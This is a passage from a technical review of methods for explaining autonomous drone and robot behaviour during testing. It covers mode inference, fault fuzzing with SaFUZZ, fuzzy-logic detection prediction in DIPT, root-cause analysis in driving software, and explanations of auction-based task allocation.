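*A modified Bellman-Ford Algorithm for Application in Symbolic Optimal Control* (Kreuzer, Weber and Knoll, 2025) tested the idea in a small-scale firefighting scenario about three metres across. One drone had to visit four target areas and return to base, while a second drone on the ground monitored it. The monitor computed a path to each remaining target and compared these paths with the first drone's position. If the drone strayed more than 7.5 centimetres from the expected path, the monitor started again. It also predicted the order of the later visits by solving for the shortest round trip.

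Kreuzer and colleagues placed the targets close together so that the paths to the first and second targets would be almost identical at the start. At time step 54 the monitor identified target 1 as the destination, but the drone was heading for target 2. The paths then separated, and the drone crossed the 7.5-centimetre limit at step 75. By step 80 the monitor had the right target and order for the rest of the mission.

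They regard the error as negligible for keeping aircraft apart, because the predicted path stayed accurate in the short term and the monitor started a correction as soon as the drone crossed the limit. They concede that safety may drop slightly while the monitor searches for the right path. That judgement is fair for air traffic, but a tester who asked at step 60 where the drone was going would have received a wrong answer, because the drone was still too close to the expected path for the monitor to detect the mistake. The monitor also had the advantage of knowing every possible target, having a model of how the drone flies, and computing the candidate paths with the same kind of controller that flew the drone.

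*Case-Based Behavior Recognition to Facilitate Planning in Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Borck, Karneeb and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that recognises a hostile aircraft's broad behaviour instead of its exact plan, because the researchers had little data on such aircraft. The program compares the aircraft's recent actions with stored cases and picks the behaviour of the closest one. The five behaviours range from "all out aggressive" to "passive". The cases come from simulated air combat in which the programmers set the hostile aircraft's behaviour, so every case is correctly labelled.

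Two choices by Borck and colleagues would worry a tester. First, their program ignores any feature that appears in only one of the two cases it is comparing. In their example, an aircraft follows another for ten seconds and then turns away, and the program still labels it "all out aggressive" because the stored case has no feature to compare with the turn. Second, they delete stored cases that have identical features but different behaviours. This keeps the collection tidy, but it removes the evidence that the observed features can't distinguish those behaviours. They had not yet evaluated the program, but they described the experiments they planned.

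### Provoking the mode change

A tester who can control the system can try to trigger a puzzling mode change instead of waiting for one. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes SaFUZZ, a tool that tries to make mode changes fail. It uses fuzzing, which means running software on many varied inputs to find the ones that break it. SaFUZZ waits until a simulated drone reaches a chosen state, then issues a command after a delay of milliseconds or seconds. It can also add wind, satellite navigation errors or compass interference.

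The researchers tried DIPT on Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their own group had developed over eight years. Such a drone is in two modes at once, one in the mission software and one in the autopilot beneath it. For example, the mission software might be in its take-off state while the autopilot is in one of its own flight modes. A human pilot can override both. DIPT's four modes are all at the mission level, so it could miss a fault in how the two levels interact.

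One failure shows how the method traces a symptom to its cause. During take-off, the drone sometimes ignored a pilot who switched to manual control. SaFUZZ repeated the test 20 times at each of three ranges of delay. The drone ignored every switch made within a second, 65 per cent of those made between one and five seconds, and none made after five seconds. When Chambers and colleagues sorted the runs by the autopilot's mode at the moment of the switch, they found that the drone had ignored every switch made while the autopilot was still in its initial stabilising mode and none made after it had moved on. The delay mattered only because it determined which mode the autopilot was in. The developers had not known about this behaviour.

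SaFUZZ automates this sorting. It tabulates the conditions of the passing and failing runs, looks for the smallest combinations that lead to failure, and draws them as a fault tree, a diagram that links a failure to the conditions that produce it. Of 11,160 simulated tests, 77 failed, and the tool reduced these to 11 distinct failures. The lead software architect helped check them against the logs. Seven were real faults in how the system changed mode, one was an autopilot fault, and three were false alarms.

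SaFUZZ evaluates each run with a decision tree that the researchers wrote by hand in about six hours, plus revisions. The tool raised the false alarms because the researchers had not allowed for the autopilot reporting its hovering mode under another name.

Chambers and colleagues ran the tool on a version of the software from January 2024. Over the next 18 months, the developers found one of the seven mode faults on their own. This is good evidence that ordinary testing misses such faults, though the count may be slightly too low. The researchers searched 889 code changes for the names of modes and states and asked the architect to confirm the result, so they may have missed a fix that mentioned neither. They also tried six of the failures on a real six-rotor drone. Four recurred, one of them so violently that the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two involved the geofence,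 the virtual boundary that the drone must stay inside, and did not recur, evidently because the simulator had modelled the geofence badly.

SaFUZZ gets the mode from the system's logs, but it can also help a tester who has to infer the mode. If four triggers can all make a drone orbit, a tester with a simulator can set them off one at a time, record what each looks like from outside and use the recordings as labelled training data. SaFUZZ's whole set of tests took 248 hours on one computer, or about 80 seconds per run, which is fast enough to make active automata learning practical too.

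| Method | What the tester must have beforehand | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| DIPT's learning classifier system | A list of modes, and flight data labelled with the right one | The current mode, with the rules behind it |
| Active automata learning | A system or simulator to run thousands of times | A state machine |
| Passive automata learning | Recorded runs, cut into named events | A state machine, part of it guesswork |
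| Hidden Markov model | The number of modes, and labelled or plentiful unlabelled flights | A probability for each mode |
| Plan recognition | The possible goals, and a model of how the drone flies | The likeliest goal |
| SaFUZZ | The modes, the correct result of each change, and logs of the real mode | The conditions under which a change fails |

For a sealed drone with no simulator, the least demanding method is to fit a hidden Markov model to unlabelled flights. The tester can first guess the number of modes from the user manual, then deliberately put the drone in the situations the manual describes, such as a low battery or a lost radio link, to identify the model's unnamed modes.

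## How can a tester tell whether the system has seen the target?

A tester who knows a drone's mode cannot always tell whether the drone has detected the target. An indicator marked "target detected" can also mislead, because it could refer to any of three things. Reported detection means that the drone's own software has registered a target, for example by sending its coordinates to the team. Implied detection means that the drone is behaving as it would after finding a target. Expected detection means that a model predicts the drone would find the target, given factors such as the lighting, the drone's height and its camera.

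Suppose a drone flies over a marker, reports nothing and continues its search pattern. If the model predicts that the drone would miss a marker in that light, the testers have probably learned only that the light was bad. If the model predicts an easy detection, they may have found a fault. But if the display showed that prediction under the label "target detected", the testers would think the drone had found a marker it had missed.

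A drone's behaviour is weak evidence either that it has seen the target or that it hasn't. Under one of the rules Homaifar and colleagues give for CUSTD, a searching drone goes to survey a location when a teammate asks for help there, so it may be surveying a target it has never detected. The researchers assume a state machine that separates high-confidence from low-confidence detections. After a low-confidence detection, the drone's next step depends on whether it has any search passes left. A drone that makes another pass may therefore have found nothing, or something it was unsure of.

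Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, describe a simulated self-driving car that stopped at the foot of a ramp. The planner was receiving unfiltered laser measurements by mistake, which made the ramp look like an obstacle. The software that recognises objects was not the cause, although anyone watching would have blamed it.

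### Which of these does DIPT show?

DIPT's fuzzy engine supplies the expected detection. The inputs Homaifar and colleagues list for it cover the aircraft, the environment, the imagery and the target, but not whether the detection software responded. They describe the engine as inferring the drone's perception of its surroundings, but if two drones fly the same pass in the same conditions, it should give both the same score, even if the detection software on one of them has crashed.

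When a CUSTD drone detects a marker, it calculates the marker's coordinates. Another part of DIPT, the comparator, compares these with the true coordinates from the simulation. The display shows the comparison during the run, and the tester can replay it afterwards from the logs.

If the drone reports a marker six metres north of its true position, the testers should suspect the position calculation rather than the detector. With the camera pointing straight down from 120 metres, a three-degree error in the drone's estimate of its tilt would shift the reported position that far.

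The team also has to decide how large an error to accept. This pass is a success if the limit is ten metres, but if the limit is five it counts as two failures, a missed marker and a false one six metres away. The limit should depend on the mission, since six metres may not matter to a second drone coming for a closer look but would matter a great deal to one dropping a package.

If the drone reports nothing, the comparator has no position to check. The tester then has to find out whether the miss was reasonable, and the fuzzy engine can help.

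### How the fuzzy engine works

DIPT first prepares the simulation data by combining measurements, aligning those taken at different rates and rescaling them. For example, combining a camera's height, field of view and image width gives a marker's size in pixels. From 120 metres up, a camera with a 40-degree field of view covers about 87 metres of ground, so a one-metre marker spans about seven pixels in an image 640 pixels wide. That size is probably more useful for predicting a detection than the height or the field of view alone.

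The engine then sorts each input into overlapping categories such as "low contrast" and "high contrast". A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value belongs to a category, so a marker's contrast can be mostly low and slightly high at the same time.

The next step is to collect rules, such as "if the light is good and the contrast is low, detection is unlikely". Homaifar and colleagues took theirs from experts and from published papers on image processing, aiming to cover every combination of categories. The number of combinations grows quickly. Wu and Mendel (2019), in *Recommendations on Designing Practical Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Systems*, suggest at most seven categories for each input, partly to keep the system easy to interpret. But even with three categories each, eight inputs would need 6,561 rules, far more than a group of experts could write carefully.

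An ordinary fuzzy system needs one exact membership figure for each value, and experts are unlikely to agree on it. DIPT uses a type-2 system, which allows for uncertainty in the membership functions. In the most common kind, interval type-2, each membership is a range. Homaifar and colleagues say this let them accommodate the different models their experts proposed.

The other reason for using ranges is sensor noise. If a light meter wavers between two readings, its output can be treated as a range. Noise matters less in DIPT's trials than in real flights, because a simulator provides the exact light level and target position. Disagreement between experts is therefore the better reason for using ranges in simulation.

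### A predicted miss, worked through

This example uses invented numbers and the standard method that Wu and Mendel recommend, because Homaifar and colleagues do not list the engine's rules or membership functions. A drone flies over a green marker on dark, wet grass in good light. The marker's contrast with the grass is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experts agree that a contrast of 0 is completely low, but disagree on how quickly "low" stops applying as contrast rises. A common membership function for "low" is the bell curve exp(−x²/2s²), where x is the contrast and s sets the curve's width. A contrast of 0.3 is low to degree 0.5 on a strict expert's curve (s ≈ 0.255) and to degree 0.7 on a more generous expert's (s ≈ 0.355). The engine keeps both values. The experts' curves for "high" are centred on 1 and make the same contrast high to a degree between 0.2 and 0.4.

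| Rule | Contrast | Light | Firing interval | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If contrast is low and light is good, detection is unlikely | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| If contrast is high and light is good, detection is likely | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.8 |

The firing interval is the range of weights a rule can have. The engine finds it by multiplying the memberships. The light is fully good, so its membership is 1 and doesn't change the result. The detection score is the average of the two outputs, weighted by how strongly each rule fires.

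To find the lowest possible score, the engine gives the unlikely-detection rule its largest weight and the likely-detection rule its smallest. The result is (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.33. For the highest score it does the reverse and gets (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.47. The final score is the midpoint, 0.40. If the engine predicts a detection only at 0.5 or above, it predicts a miss. With more rules, an algorithm has to search for the combinations of weights that produce the lowest and highest scores.

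A tester could then read:

> The drone passed over the marker and reported no target. The model also predicted a miss, mainly because the marker had low contrast with the ground. The model's detection score was 0.40, with a range of 0.33 to 0.47, below the 0.50 needed to predict a detection. The experts disagree about how low the contrast was, but the prediction is a miss either way. A tester can check this explanation by repeating the pass with a brighter marker.

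The last sentence matters because the engine has explained its own prediction, not the drone's miss. It would have produced the same report if the detection software had crashed before the pass. If the drone also misses a bright marker, low contrast was not the whole reason.

The report should also include the range, because it shows whether the experts' disagreement could change the prediction. The type-2 method adds nothing to the score itself here, since an ordinary fuzzy system using the middle of each firing interval, 0.6 and 0.3, would also score this pass at 0.40. With firing intervals of 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, the score would be about 0.42, but the range would run from 0.26 to about 0.58, so the tester should treat the prediction as undecided. Wu and Mendel note that practical applications have almost never used this range. They also advise designers to build the best ordinary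 system they can and move to type-2 only if that system performs badly.

However, a narrow range does not show that the rules suit the situation. If both rules fired at a tenth of the strength, the weighted average and its range would stay the same, even though the marker would barely fit either rule. A tester would notice this only if DIPT's display also showed the firing intervals.

A score of 0.40 does not mean that the drone has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the marker. To measure that chance, a team would have to fly many simulated passes that score about 0.40 and count how often the drone detects the marker. Homaifar and colleagues tested the engine on newly generated scenarios and report that it classified the drones' perception performance "very well", but they give no accuracy figure.

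### Inspecting only the flagged scenarios

DIPT's early reports on missed targets show the drone's flight and perception alongside the engine's prediction and rules. *Automatic Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, by members of the same group, describes a tool that applies type-2 fuzzy logic to large batches of simulated scenarios. The tool reports root causes and flags the scenarios that need attention, so a tester can read the reports and inspect those scenarios instead of reviewing every moment of every run. The researchers say they applied it successfully to CUSTD's perception system.

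Comparing the expected detection with the reported one is a natural way to decide what to flag.

| The model predicts | The drone reports | Possible reasons | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection | A detection | Normal operation, or a false alarm elsewhere | Check the reported position |
| A detection | Nothing | A fault in the drone, or a wrong rule | Inspect the run |
| A miss | A detection | A better detector than the experts assumed, or a false alarm | Check the position, then inspect the run |
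| A miss | Nothing | Hard conditions, or a fault that they hide | Repeat some of these runs in easier conditions |

A tool that flags scenarios for inspection could save a lot of work, but its value depends mostly on the faults it misses. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scenarios contain real faults, and the tool flags 500 scenarios, including 180 of the 200. The tester finds 90 per cent of the faults by inspecting only 5 per cent of the scenarios. The other 20 faulty scenarios are among the 9,500 that nobody plans to inspect. If the tester checks 100 of those at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 19 per cent.

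False flags waste time, but the tester can see them, unlike the cases the tool misses. To measure those misses, a team could plant known faults in the simulated drones, or have people inspect one whole batch without using the flags. A single rate of agreement between the tool and human testers could mislead, just as a single accuracy figure for the modes could. In the invented batch, the tool is correct on 96.6 per cent of the scenarios, but a tool that never flagged anything would be correct on 98 per cent.

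### Finding the faulty module by correcting it

In 2025, Wang and colleagues presented a method for finding the cause of a miss inside the system. Their main test case is Autoware, open-source driving software that combines camera images with laser scans. Several of its modules detect objects, and others combine and check the results, estimate the objects' shapes and track the objects. When the whole system misses an object, many modules may have produced wrong output, some only because their input was already wrong.

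The method records each module's output and compares it with the ground truth to find whether the module missed an object, reported one that wasn't there, misclassified an object, or got its position or size wrong. Then it replaces a suspect module's output with the correct one and runs the scenario again. If the system now finds the object, the correction has removed the cause of the failure.

Testing every combination of modules would take too long, so the method starts where branches of the system meet. It corrects the shorter branch and checks the combined result. If the result is now right, it drops the other branches and searches within the corrected one. If not, it drops the corrected branch and continues with the rest. Once it has a single chain of modules, it corrects the first half of the chain. If the failure persists, the second half must contain a fault. It then checks the first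 half separately, because a chain can contain more than one fault.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven groups of real faults that developers had reported for Autoware, all of which involved missed objects. About 96 per cent of the modules the method named were real causes, and it found about 95 per cent of all the causes. It needed about three corrections per failure and less than five minutes. The best of the three rival methods found 65 per cent of the causes.

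The researchers also planted faults, including false objects and wrong positions. When there were several faults at once, the method found about 90 per cent of the faulty modules, and no other method they compared found much more than half.

These scores depend on what counts as a complete answer. Autoware can miss a traffic cone because all three of its routes to a detection fail, and repairing one route may restore the detection. In the headline figures, an answer counts as complete if it finds all the faults on one route. For the version of Autoware that combines the camera and the laser scanner in this way, the combined score for precision and completeness was about 97 per cent by that standard, but 78 per cent when the method had to find the faults on every route. A tester who wants to know how many parts of the system are weak needs the faults on every route, although one route may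 be enough for a developer who needs a quick repair.

The method traced two failures on a real car. In one, the car missed a pedestrian standing next to a parked vehicle about 13 metres ahead. After the researchers corrected the module that groups laser points into objects, the system found the pedestrian. In the other, the car missed a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. One laser-based detector had missed the cone, and a later module would have discarded it anyway, so the researchers had to correct both. In ten more scenarios on Apollo, another open-source driving system, the method found every faulty module.

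This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a fuzzy rule that fits the conditions, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and watched the failure disappear. But the tester must be able to replace messages inside the software, which is not possible with a sealed commercial drone. The method also assumes that each fault it looks for is enough to cause the failure by itself. Wang and colleagues found no Autoware failure that needed two faults, though they accept that other systems may have such failures.

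For the marker on wet grass, correcting the detector's output would show that the detector was at fault, but not why it missed the marker. The fuzzy engine gives a possible reason, low contrast, but cannot confirm which module failed. A team with access to the software would benefit from using both methods.

### What if the experts are wrong about the camera?

DIPT's rules describe the conditions that experts expect to make a target hard to detect. A detector trained on pictures may depend on other things. People who understand cameras will think of light, distance and contrast, but they are unlikely to write a rule about the colour of the grass in the training pictures.

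Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn fuzzy rules from a detector's actual misses instead of relying on experts. They ran YOLOv5, a widely available object detector, on street photographs labelled with the weather, type of scene and time of day, and measured each picture's brightness, contrast and clarity. Their program sorted the conditions into ten groups and learned a rule for each. Two groups came out as unreliable. One was typified by a dark city street on a clear night, as most experts would expect, and the other by a city street on an overcast day. A group typified by a snowy street in daylight came out as reliable, though an expert would probably have ranked it as less reliable than the overcast street.

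Learned rules can be poor at predicting a detector's misses. Salvi and colleagues tested theirs on pictures not used in training, after removing pictures from the two unreliable groups. By their figures, the fuzzy rules predicted only about 4 per cent of the misses. Random guessing predicted about half, but it raised false alarms on 24 per cent of the pictures, compared with 1.4 per cent for the fuzzy rules. Two other standard methods, trained on the same conditions, did about as well as guessing.

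Salvi and colleagues' results show that a rule can be easy to read and learned from the real detector, but still predict individual misses poorly. A likely reason is that weather and image quality reveal too little about the objects, such as whether a car is half hidden behind a van. Salvi and colleagues argue instead that their rules had little left to improve, since they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. That is hard to accept, because the detector still missed something in about 41 per cent of the remaining pictures. DIPT's inputs include information about the target, which may help.

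Expert rules are useful even though they can't explain why a drone missed a target. If the rules predict a detection and the drone misses, the tester knows to look closer. A team that found repeated mismatches over wet grass could eventually work out that wet grass affects detection. A detector that finds 90 per cent of markers in good conditions still misses one in ten, so the team should repeat the run before concluding that either the drone or the rule is wrong. If the rules are often wrong, the tool will flag so many runs that it saves the tester little work.

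The reply fails when the rules predict the right result for the wrong reason. Suppose the detector struggles on dark grass regardless of contrast. A dark green marker on dark grass also has low contrast, so the rules predict a miss, the drone misses the marker, and the tester sees no mismatch. The tester reads that low contrast caused the miss, and the developers may spend weeks improving the camera. To separate the two causes, the team can place a bright yellow marker on the same dark grass. The rules now predict a detection, and if the drone still misses the marker, contrast was not the problem.

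## Why did this vehicle get the task?

When a search drone detects a possible target, the team has to decide which drone will survey it, and drone teams often do this by auction. The drone that found the target announces the job by radio, the drones that could do it reply with bids, and the best bid wins. Godoy and Gini, who study auctions among robots, describe a bid as the value of the task to the bidder, or as a number related to something measurable, such as distance. The highest bid wins if bids represent value, and the lowest wins if they represent something the team wants to minimize.

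In the auction that Georgia Tech described for CUSTD in 2010, a drone over a target queries nearby aircraft to find the closest one with a particular sensor. The aircraft that best meets both conditions gets the task. In one experiment, this kind of bidding cut the travel needed to complete a task by nearly 50 per cent. The developers were still working on the auctions then, so the simulated drones that Homaifar and colleagues tried DIPT on may have followed a different rule.

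Distance may not be the main consideration. Funk (2012) describes a military exercise in which three small Raven drones searched the roads ahead of a convoy. When a possible threat was reported, the Ravens held an auction to choose which of them would investigate. The Raven whose sensor best suited the target had the most points to bid, so it won, and the others kept searching. An observer with a map could have seen where each Raven was, but not how well its sensor suited the target.

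### When the nearer drone loses

In this invented example, drone A is 400 metres from a new target but is already surveying another one. Drone B is 700 metres away and free. Each drone bids its distance in metres, plus a penalty of 500 if it is busy, and the lowest total wins.

| Drone | Distance | Busy penalty | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| B | 700 | 0 | 700 |

The auction works as designed and gives B the job. But a tester who sees only the drones' positions will see B fly 700 metres to a target that was 400 metres from A, and will probably report a fault.

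The tester wants to know why B got the job and not A, which requires a contrastive explanation, one that compares what happened with a named alternative. A lost because it was busy, and it would have won if its penalty had been below 300. The tester can check this in a simulator by setting the penalty to 250 and rerunning the auction. A should then bid 650 and win.

A would also have won if it had been less than 200 metres away, or if B had been more than 900 metres away. The explanation based on the penalty is more useful because somebody chose the penalty and can change it. It also shows how firm the result was, since reducing the penalty from 500 to 450 would have made no difference.

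None of this shows that 500 is a sensible penalty. A fixed penalty is the same for a drone that has just begun a survey as for one that is ten seconds from finishing, and the test team may well think that is a poor rule.

Several other causes would have looked the same on the map. A may have lacked the required sensor, in which case it could not have won whatever the penalty. It may have been free but bid 800 and lost because of a real fault, with its navigation software wrongly placing it 800 metres from the target. Or its bid may never have reached the drone running the auction. The team would do nothing about the missing sensor, but it would repair the navigation software or look into the radio link.

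### What DIPT leaves out

Homaifar and colleagues say in their abstract that DIPT will explain why a drone received a particular task, but their results include only the trigger, which is that the drone found a potential target and won or lost the auction. This explains why B left its search pattern but not why B's bid beat A's, which is what the tester wanted to know.

DIPT could hardly do more with only telemetry and scenario data. The researchers' list of the data it logs includes no bids or other messages between the drones.

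| What the tester needs | Why | How to get it without opening the software |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement | It sets the job's requirements | Record and decode the team's radio messages |
| Each drone's equipment | A drone without the right sensor can't compete | Inspect the drones |
| The bids | They show who won and by how much | Record and decode the messages |
| Distances to the target | They are part of each bid | Use telemetry, though the drone may have used a wrong position |
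| Which drones were busy | Busy drones pay a penalty | Infer each drone's mode |
| The size of the penalty | It can reverse the result | Estimate it from many auctions |

Even a complete set of messages would leave some bids unexplained. In *Progress on Agent Coordination with Cooperative Auctions*, Koenig credits auctions with saving communication because bidders send only essential summary information. In the example, A's message might contain only its name and the number 900. A tester who knows that A was 400 metres away can work out that something added 500 to its bid, but not whether it was a busy penalty, a low battery or a mistake.

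A tester who knows the form of the rule can estimate the penalty from results alone. Because B won, the penalty must be more than 300 metres. If a busy drone 100 metres from another target beats a free one 900 metres away, the penalty must be less than 800 metres. In a simulator, the tester can then place the drones so that each new auction halves the remaining range. Four more auctions would narrow it from 500 metres to about 31. If the results contradict each other, for instance by putting the penalty both above 600 metres and below 400, the tester has the wrong rule, and something else, such as battery level, is affecting the bids.

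### Checking whether the bids are accurate

A drone can also lose because its estimate of the cost is wrong. *Dynamic, Cooperative Multi-Robot Patrolling with a Team of UAVs* (Pippin, Christensen and Weiss, 2013) presents a way to monitor drones from outside that testers could adapt to check for this error. In a simulation, three drones patrolled a set of locations and reported whether they had detected a target at each. A fourth drone followed each of them in turn. It did not have their planned routes, but it could observe their position and speed and receive their reports. It checked each report by taking its own sensor reading at the same spot.

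Each drone's trust score was roughly the share of its checked reports that proved right, excluding correct reports that there was no target. After about an hour, the three drones' scores were in the same order as their sensors' accuracy. Pippin and colleagues say a monitor could also check the accuracy of a drone's cost estimates, but their experiment covered only detection.

To check bids in the same way, a team could compare the winner's bid with the distance it then flies. If B bids 700 metres and flies 1,000, its estimate was 300 metres too low. But only the winner flies to the target, so nobody learns whether the losing bids were right. Because the lowest bid wins, the team will catch a drone that underestimates its distances and wins too often, but one that overestimates them will keep losing and seem unlucky. In a simulator, the team can check A's losing bid by removing B, running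 the scenario again and measuring how far A flies.

Trust scores can determine which vehicle gets a task. In earlier work, Pippin and colleagues removed untrusted robots from the team and divided their jobs among the rest. *Incentive based cooperation in multi-agent auctions* (2012) describes a related method that detects team members that are not contributing and takes this into account when forming teams. In a team like this, a drone could be close, free and equipped for a job but not get it because of its record on earlier flights. A tester would need the trust scores to explain that, because the reason wouldn't show up in anything from the current flight.

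### What if the other drone had gone?

A tester who doubts an assignment usually has another in mind that they think is better. *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) presents a program that responds to such alternatives. The program assigns tasks to people rather than robots, and it is given the cost of every task for each person.

The program chooses an assignment by simulating a negotiation. It offers an assignment, and if anyone rejects it, the next person proposes whichever remaining assignment suits them best. The program works backwards from the last possible offer to find an assignment that everyone would accept because rejecting it would leave each of them worse off.

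Someone who thinks the result is unfair can propose an alternative. The program then simulates the negotiation that would follow and shows the offers and rejections as a tree, which ends in an assignment no better for the objector than the original. In one example with two people and five projects, the program gives the second person projects 2 and 5. That person would rather hand over project 2, but a tree of length three shows that they would gain nothing by it.

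Zahedi and colleagues asked 38 students to judge how a program assigned tasks for cooking a restaurant meal and for a class project. Most thought the program's choice was fair. Those who preferred a different assignment rated three kinds of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Meal: understandable | Meal: convincing | Project: understandable | Project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare statement that the others would refuse | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
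| A list of all the costs | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| The negotiation tree | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The tree was no more convincing than the full list for the meal, which had three tasks. For the project, which had five, it was the most convincing of the three explanations but also the hardest to understand. Only people who disputed the assignment rated the explanations, and they were fewer than half of the 38 participants in each scenario. In a second study, 40 graduate students saw only the tree, and those who disputed the assignment found it understandable and moderately convincing on average.

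In the researchers' simulations, people who underestimated their teammates' costs objected more and needed longer explanations, while those who overestimated them had no better alternative to propose. A tester with only a map would underestimate A's cost, because it looks like 400 when it is really 900.

A tester can check why a drone got a task by working out what would have happened if another drone had taken it. Suppose A has 100 metres of its current survey left. If B takes the new target, B flies 700 metres and A finishes its 100, for a total of 800. If A takes the new target instead, it flies 400 metres, and B has to fly 1,000 metres to A's old position and then finish the last 100. That total is 1,500, so sending A, the nearer drone, would have nearly doubled the team's travel.

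This calculation shows that the choice was good, but the drones didn't make it this way. They compared 900 with 700, using the penalty of 500 as a crude allowance for what is lost by abandoning a survey. In another layout, the same penalty could produce a bad choice. Zahedi and colleagues' trees don have this gap between explanation and decision, because the program explains its assignment with the same kind of simulated negotiation it used to make it.

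Working through the alternative assignment matters even more when the value of sending one drone depends on where the others go. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2025) presents a market-based method for teams whose rewards are linked in this way. For example, an infrared camera may be worth more at a target where another drone is already filming in ordinary light. An explanation that compared only A with B would then omit that other drone, even though its position affected the choice.

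### When no single drone decided

Some teams of drones auction jobs among themselves without an auctioneer. Each drone keeps a list of the best bid it has received for every job, passes the list to its neighbours, and gives up a job when it receives a better bid for it. The assignment is settled when the lists agree, though it is possible that no single drone ever had all the information behind it.

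Suppose the team has a third drone, C, which is free and 300 metres from the target. It bids 300, but a hill blocks its radio and the bid reaches nobody. B compares its own 700 with A's 900 and takes the job. The logs of A and B contain no error, and C's log shows only its bid and a later message that B had the job. A tester has to compare all three logs to find that no one received C's bid. The explanation is that C would have won if its bid had arrived in time.

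To show whether a lost message caused the odd assignment, the drones must have synchronized clocks and record the messages they receive as well as those they send. A radio receiver on the ground can't replace these records because it may pick up a bid that B could not. In a simulator, the tester can deliver the missing message and run the auction again. If C wins, the lost message was the cause. The team still has to decide whether to improve the radio or make the drones wait longer for bids.

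Some teams don't bid for tasks. Each drone might instead fly to the nearest target that no other drone is circling, while keeping 200 metres away from its teammates. If A turns aside to avoid C, B may reach the target first. Saying only that B got there first would leave out C's effect on the result. To check that effect, the tester can repeat the run with and without C, preferably many times, because small differences in wind and timing can change who arrives first. If A gets the task in 80 runs out of 100 without C and in 15 out of 100 with it, C's path accounts for most of the difference. If A gets it about half the time either way, chance decided between A and B, so both must be able to do the task.

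### Teams that learned to share the work

A team can also learn to divide its work by trial and error, with rewards for completing tasks, in which case there is no bidding rule to look up. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) explains such teams from records of what each robot did. It assumes that each robot acts on its own limited view and that the robots have no common clock.

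The method first lists the tasks each robot completed, in order, and joins the lists wherever robots did a task together. For example, robot A searches the north strip and robot B the south strip, and then they survey a target together. Robot C photographs a bridge alone. The joined lists show that both searches came before the survey, but not whether the photograph did.

The method then takes many simulated runs, compares the points where the robots completed a given task with the points where they did not, and looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates them. If a tester asks when A and B survey the target, the answer would be that the two strips *must* have been searched and the bridge *may* need to have been photographed. If the tester asks why they don't survey it when only the north strip has been searched, the method lists the missing conditions. It can also list the tasks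 that follow the survey and those that may follow it.

Boggess and colleagues compared this with an existing method for single robots, which they ran on each robot separately before merging the results. In a study of a search-and-rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks, 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour much more accurately with the new explanations. Part of the advantage probably comes from the word "may", since the older method presents every condition as certain. In another study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly using the new method's summaries of the team's plans, compared with 3.1 using separate charts for each robot.

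The explanations can stay short even for a larger team. With nine robots and seven search-and-rescue tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 9 certain conditions and 2 uncertain ones, compared with 54 from the older method. But with four robots working asynchronously on 19 warehouse tasks, the answers contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which would be of little use to a tester. The nine-robot team also produced a different plan in each of 100 runs, so showing the most frequent plan, as the researchers suggest, would not work there.

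Testers may be able to do better, because a simulator records when each task was finished. With those times, a tester could tell whether C photographed the bridge before or after the survey in each run, which might remove many of the uncertain conditions.

The conditions reported as certain also need checking, because "must" means only that a condition held whenever the robots completed the task in the recorded runs. If A always searches the north strip first because it is nearest the launch site, the method will report that A must search the strip before surveying the target, even if A would do the survey without searching it. The tester can check this by launching A from the south.

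## How is an inferred reason put into words?

An inference about a drone's behaviour usually produces a few values, such as "orbit", "battery below 20 per cent" and a confidence of 0.8. A person or program then decides which of these to mention and writes the sentence. The explanation can mislead a tester if the inference is wrong or if the wording claims more than the inference supports.

### A model made from an expert's remarks

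*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat interface through which operators can ask what an underwater vehicle is doing and why. To build it, researchers at Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte, a company that makes software for such vehicles, had an expert watch videos of missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud. They turned this "speak-aloud" commentary into a decision tree, a branching series of conditions that leads to the possible reasons for each manoeuvre.

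When an operator asks why, the program compares the tree with the mission's status and history and picks out the reasons that fit. It rates its confidence in each as high (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80) or low (below 40). In one example, the program gives two possible reasons why a vehicle is spiralling upwards, each with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of five metres. When the operator asks again later, the program has more data and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. It can also explain why something isn't happening, for instance that the vehicle may not take a GPS fix during its current transit.

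The program writes its answers by filling in templates. The researchers chose templates because their customers, such as armed forces and energy companies, wanted wording that does not vary.

The method works with any autonomy software, even a neural network, because it doesn't depend on the software's internal workings. But its reasons come from an expert explaining a normal mission, so they describe what the vehicle is meant to do. If a jammed fin made the vehicle spiral upwards, a tree containing only the two reasons above would still give the GPS fix and the safe depth as possible explanations. "High confidence" therefore means confidence in one of the reasons the expert thought of.

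### One reason or several?

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested different styles of explanation on 21 people (18 men and 3 women) who worked in software for underwater vehicles. On average, the participants rated their own understanding of how such vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7.

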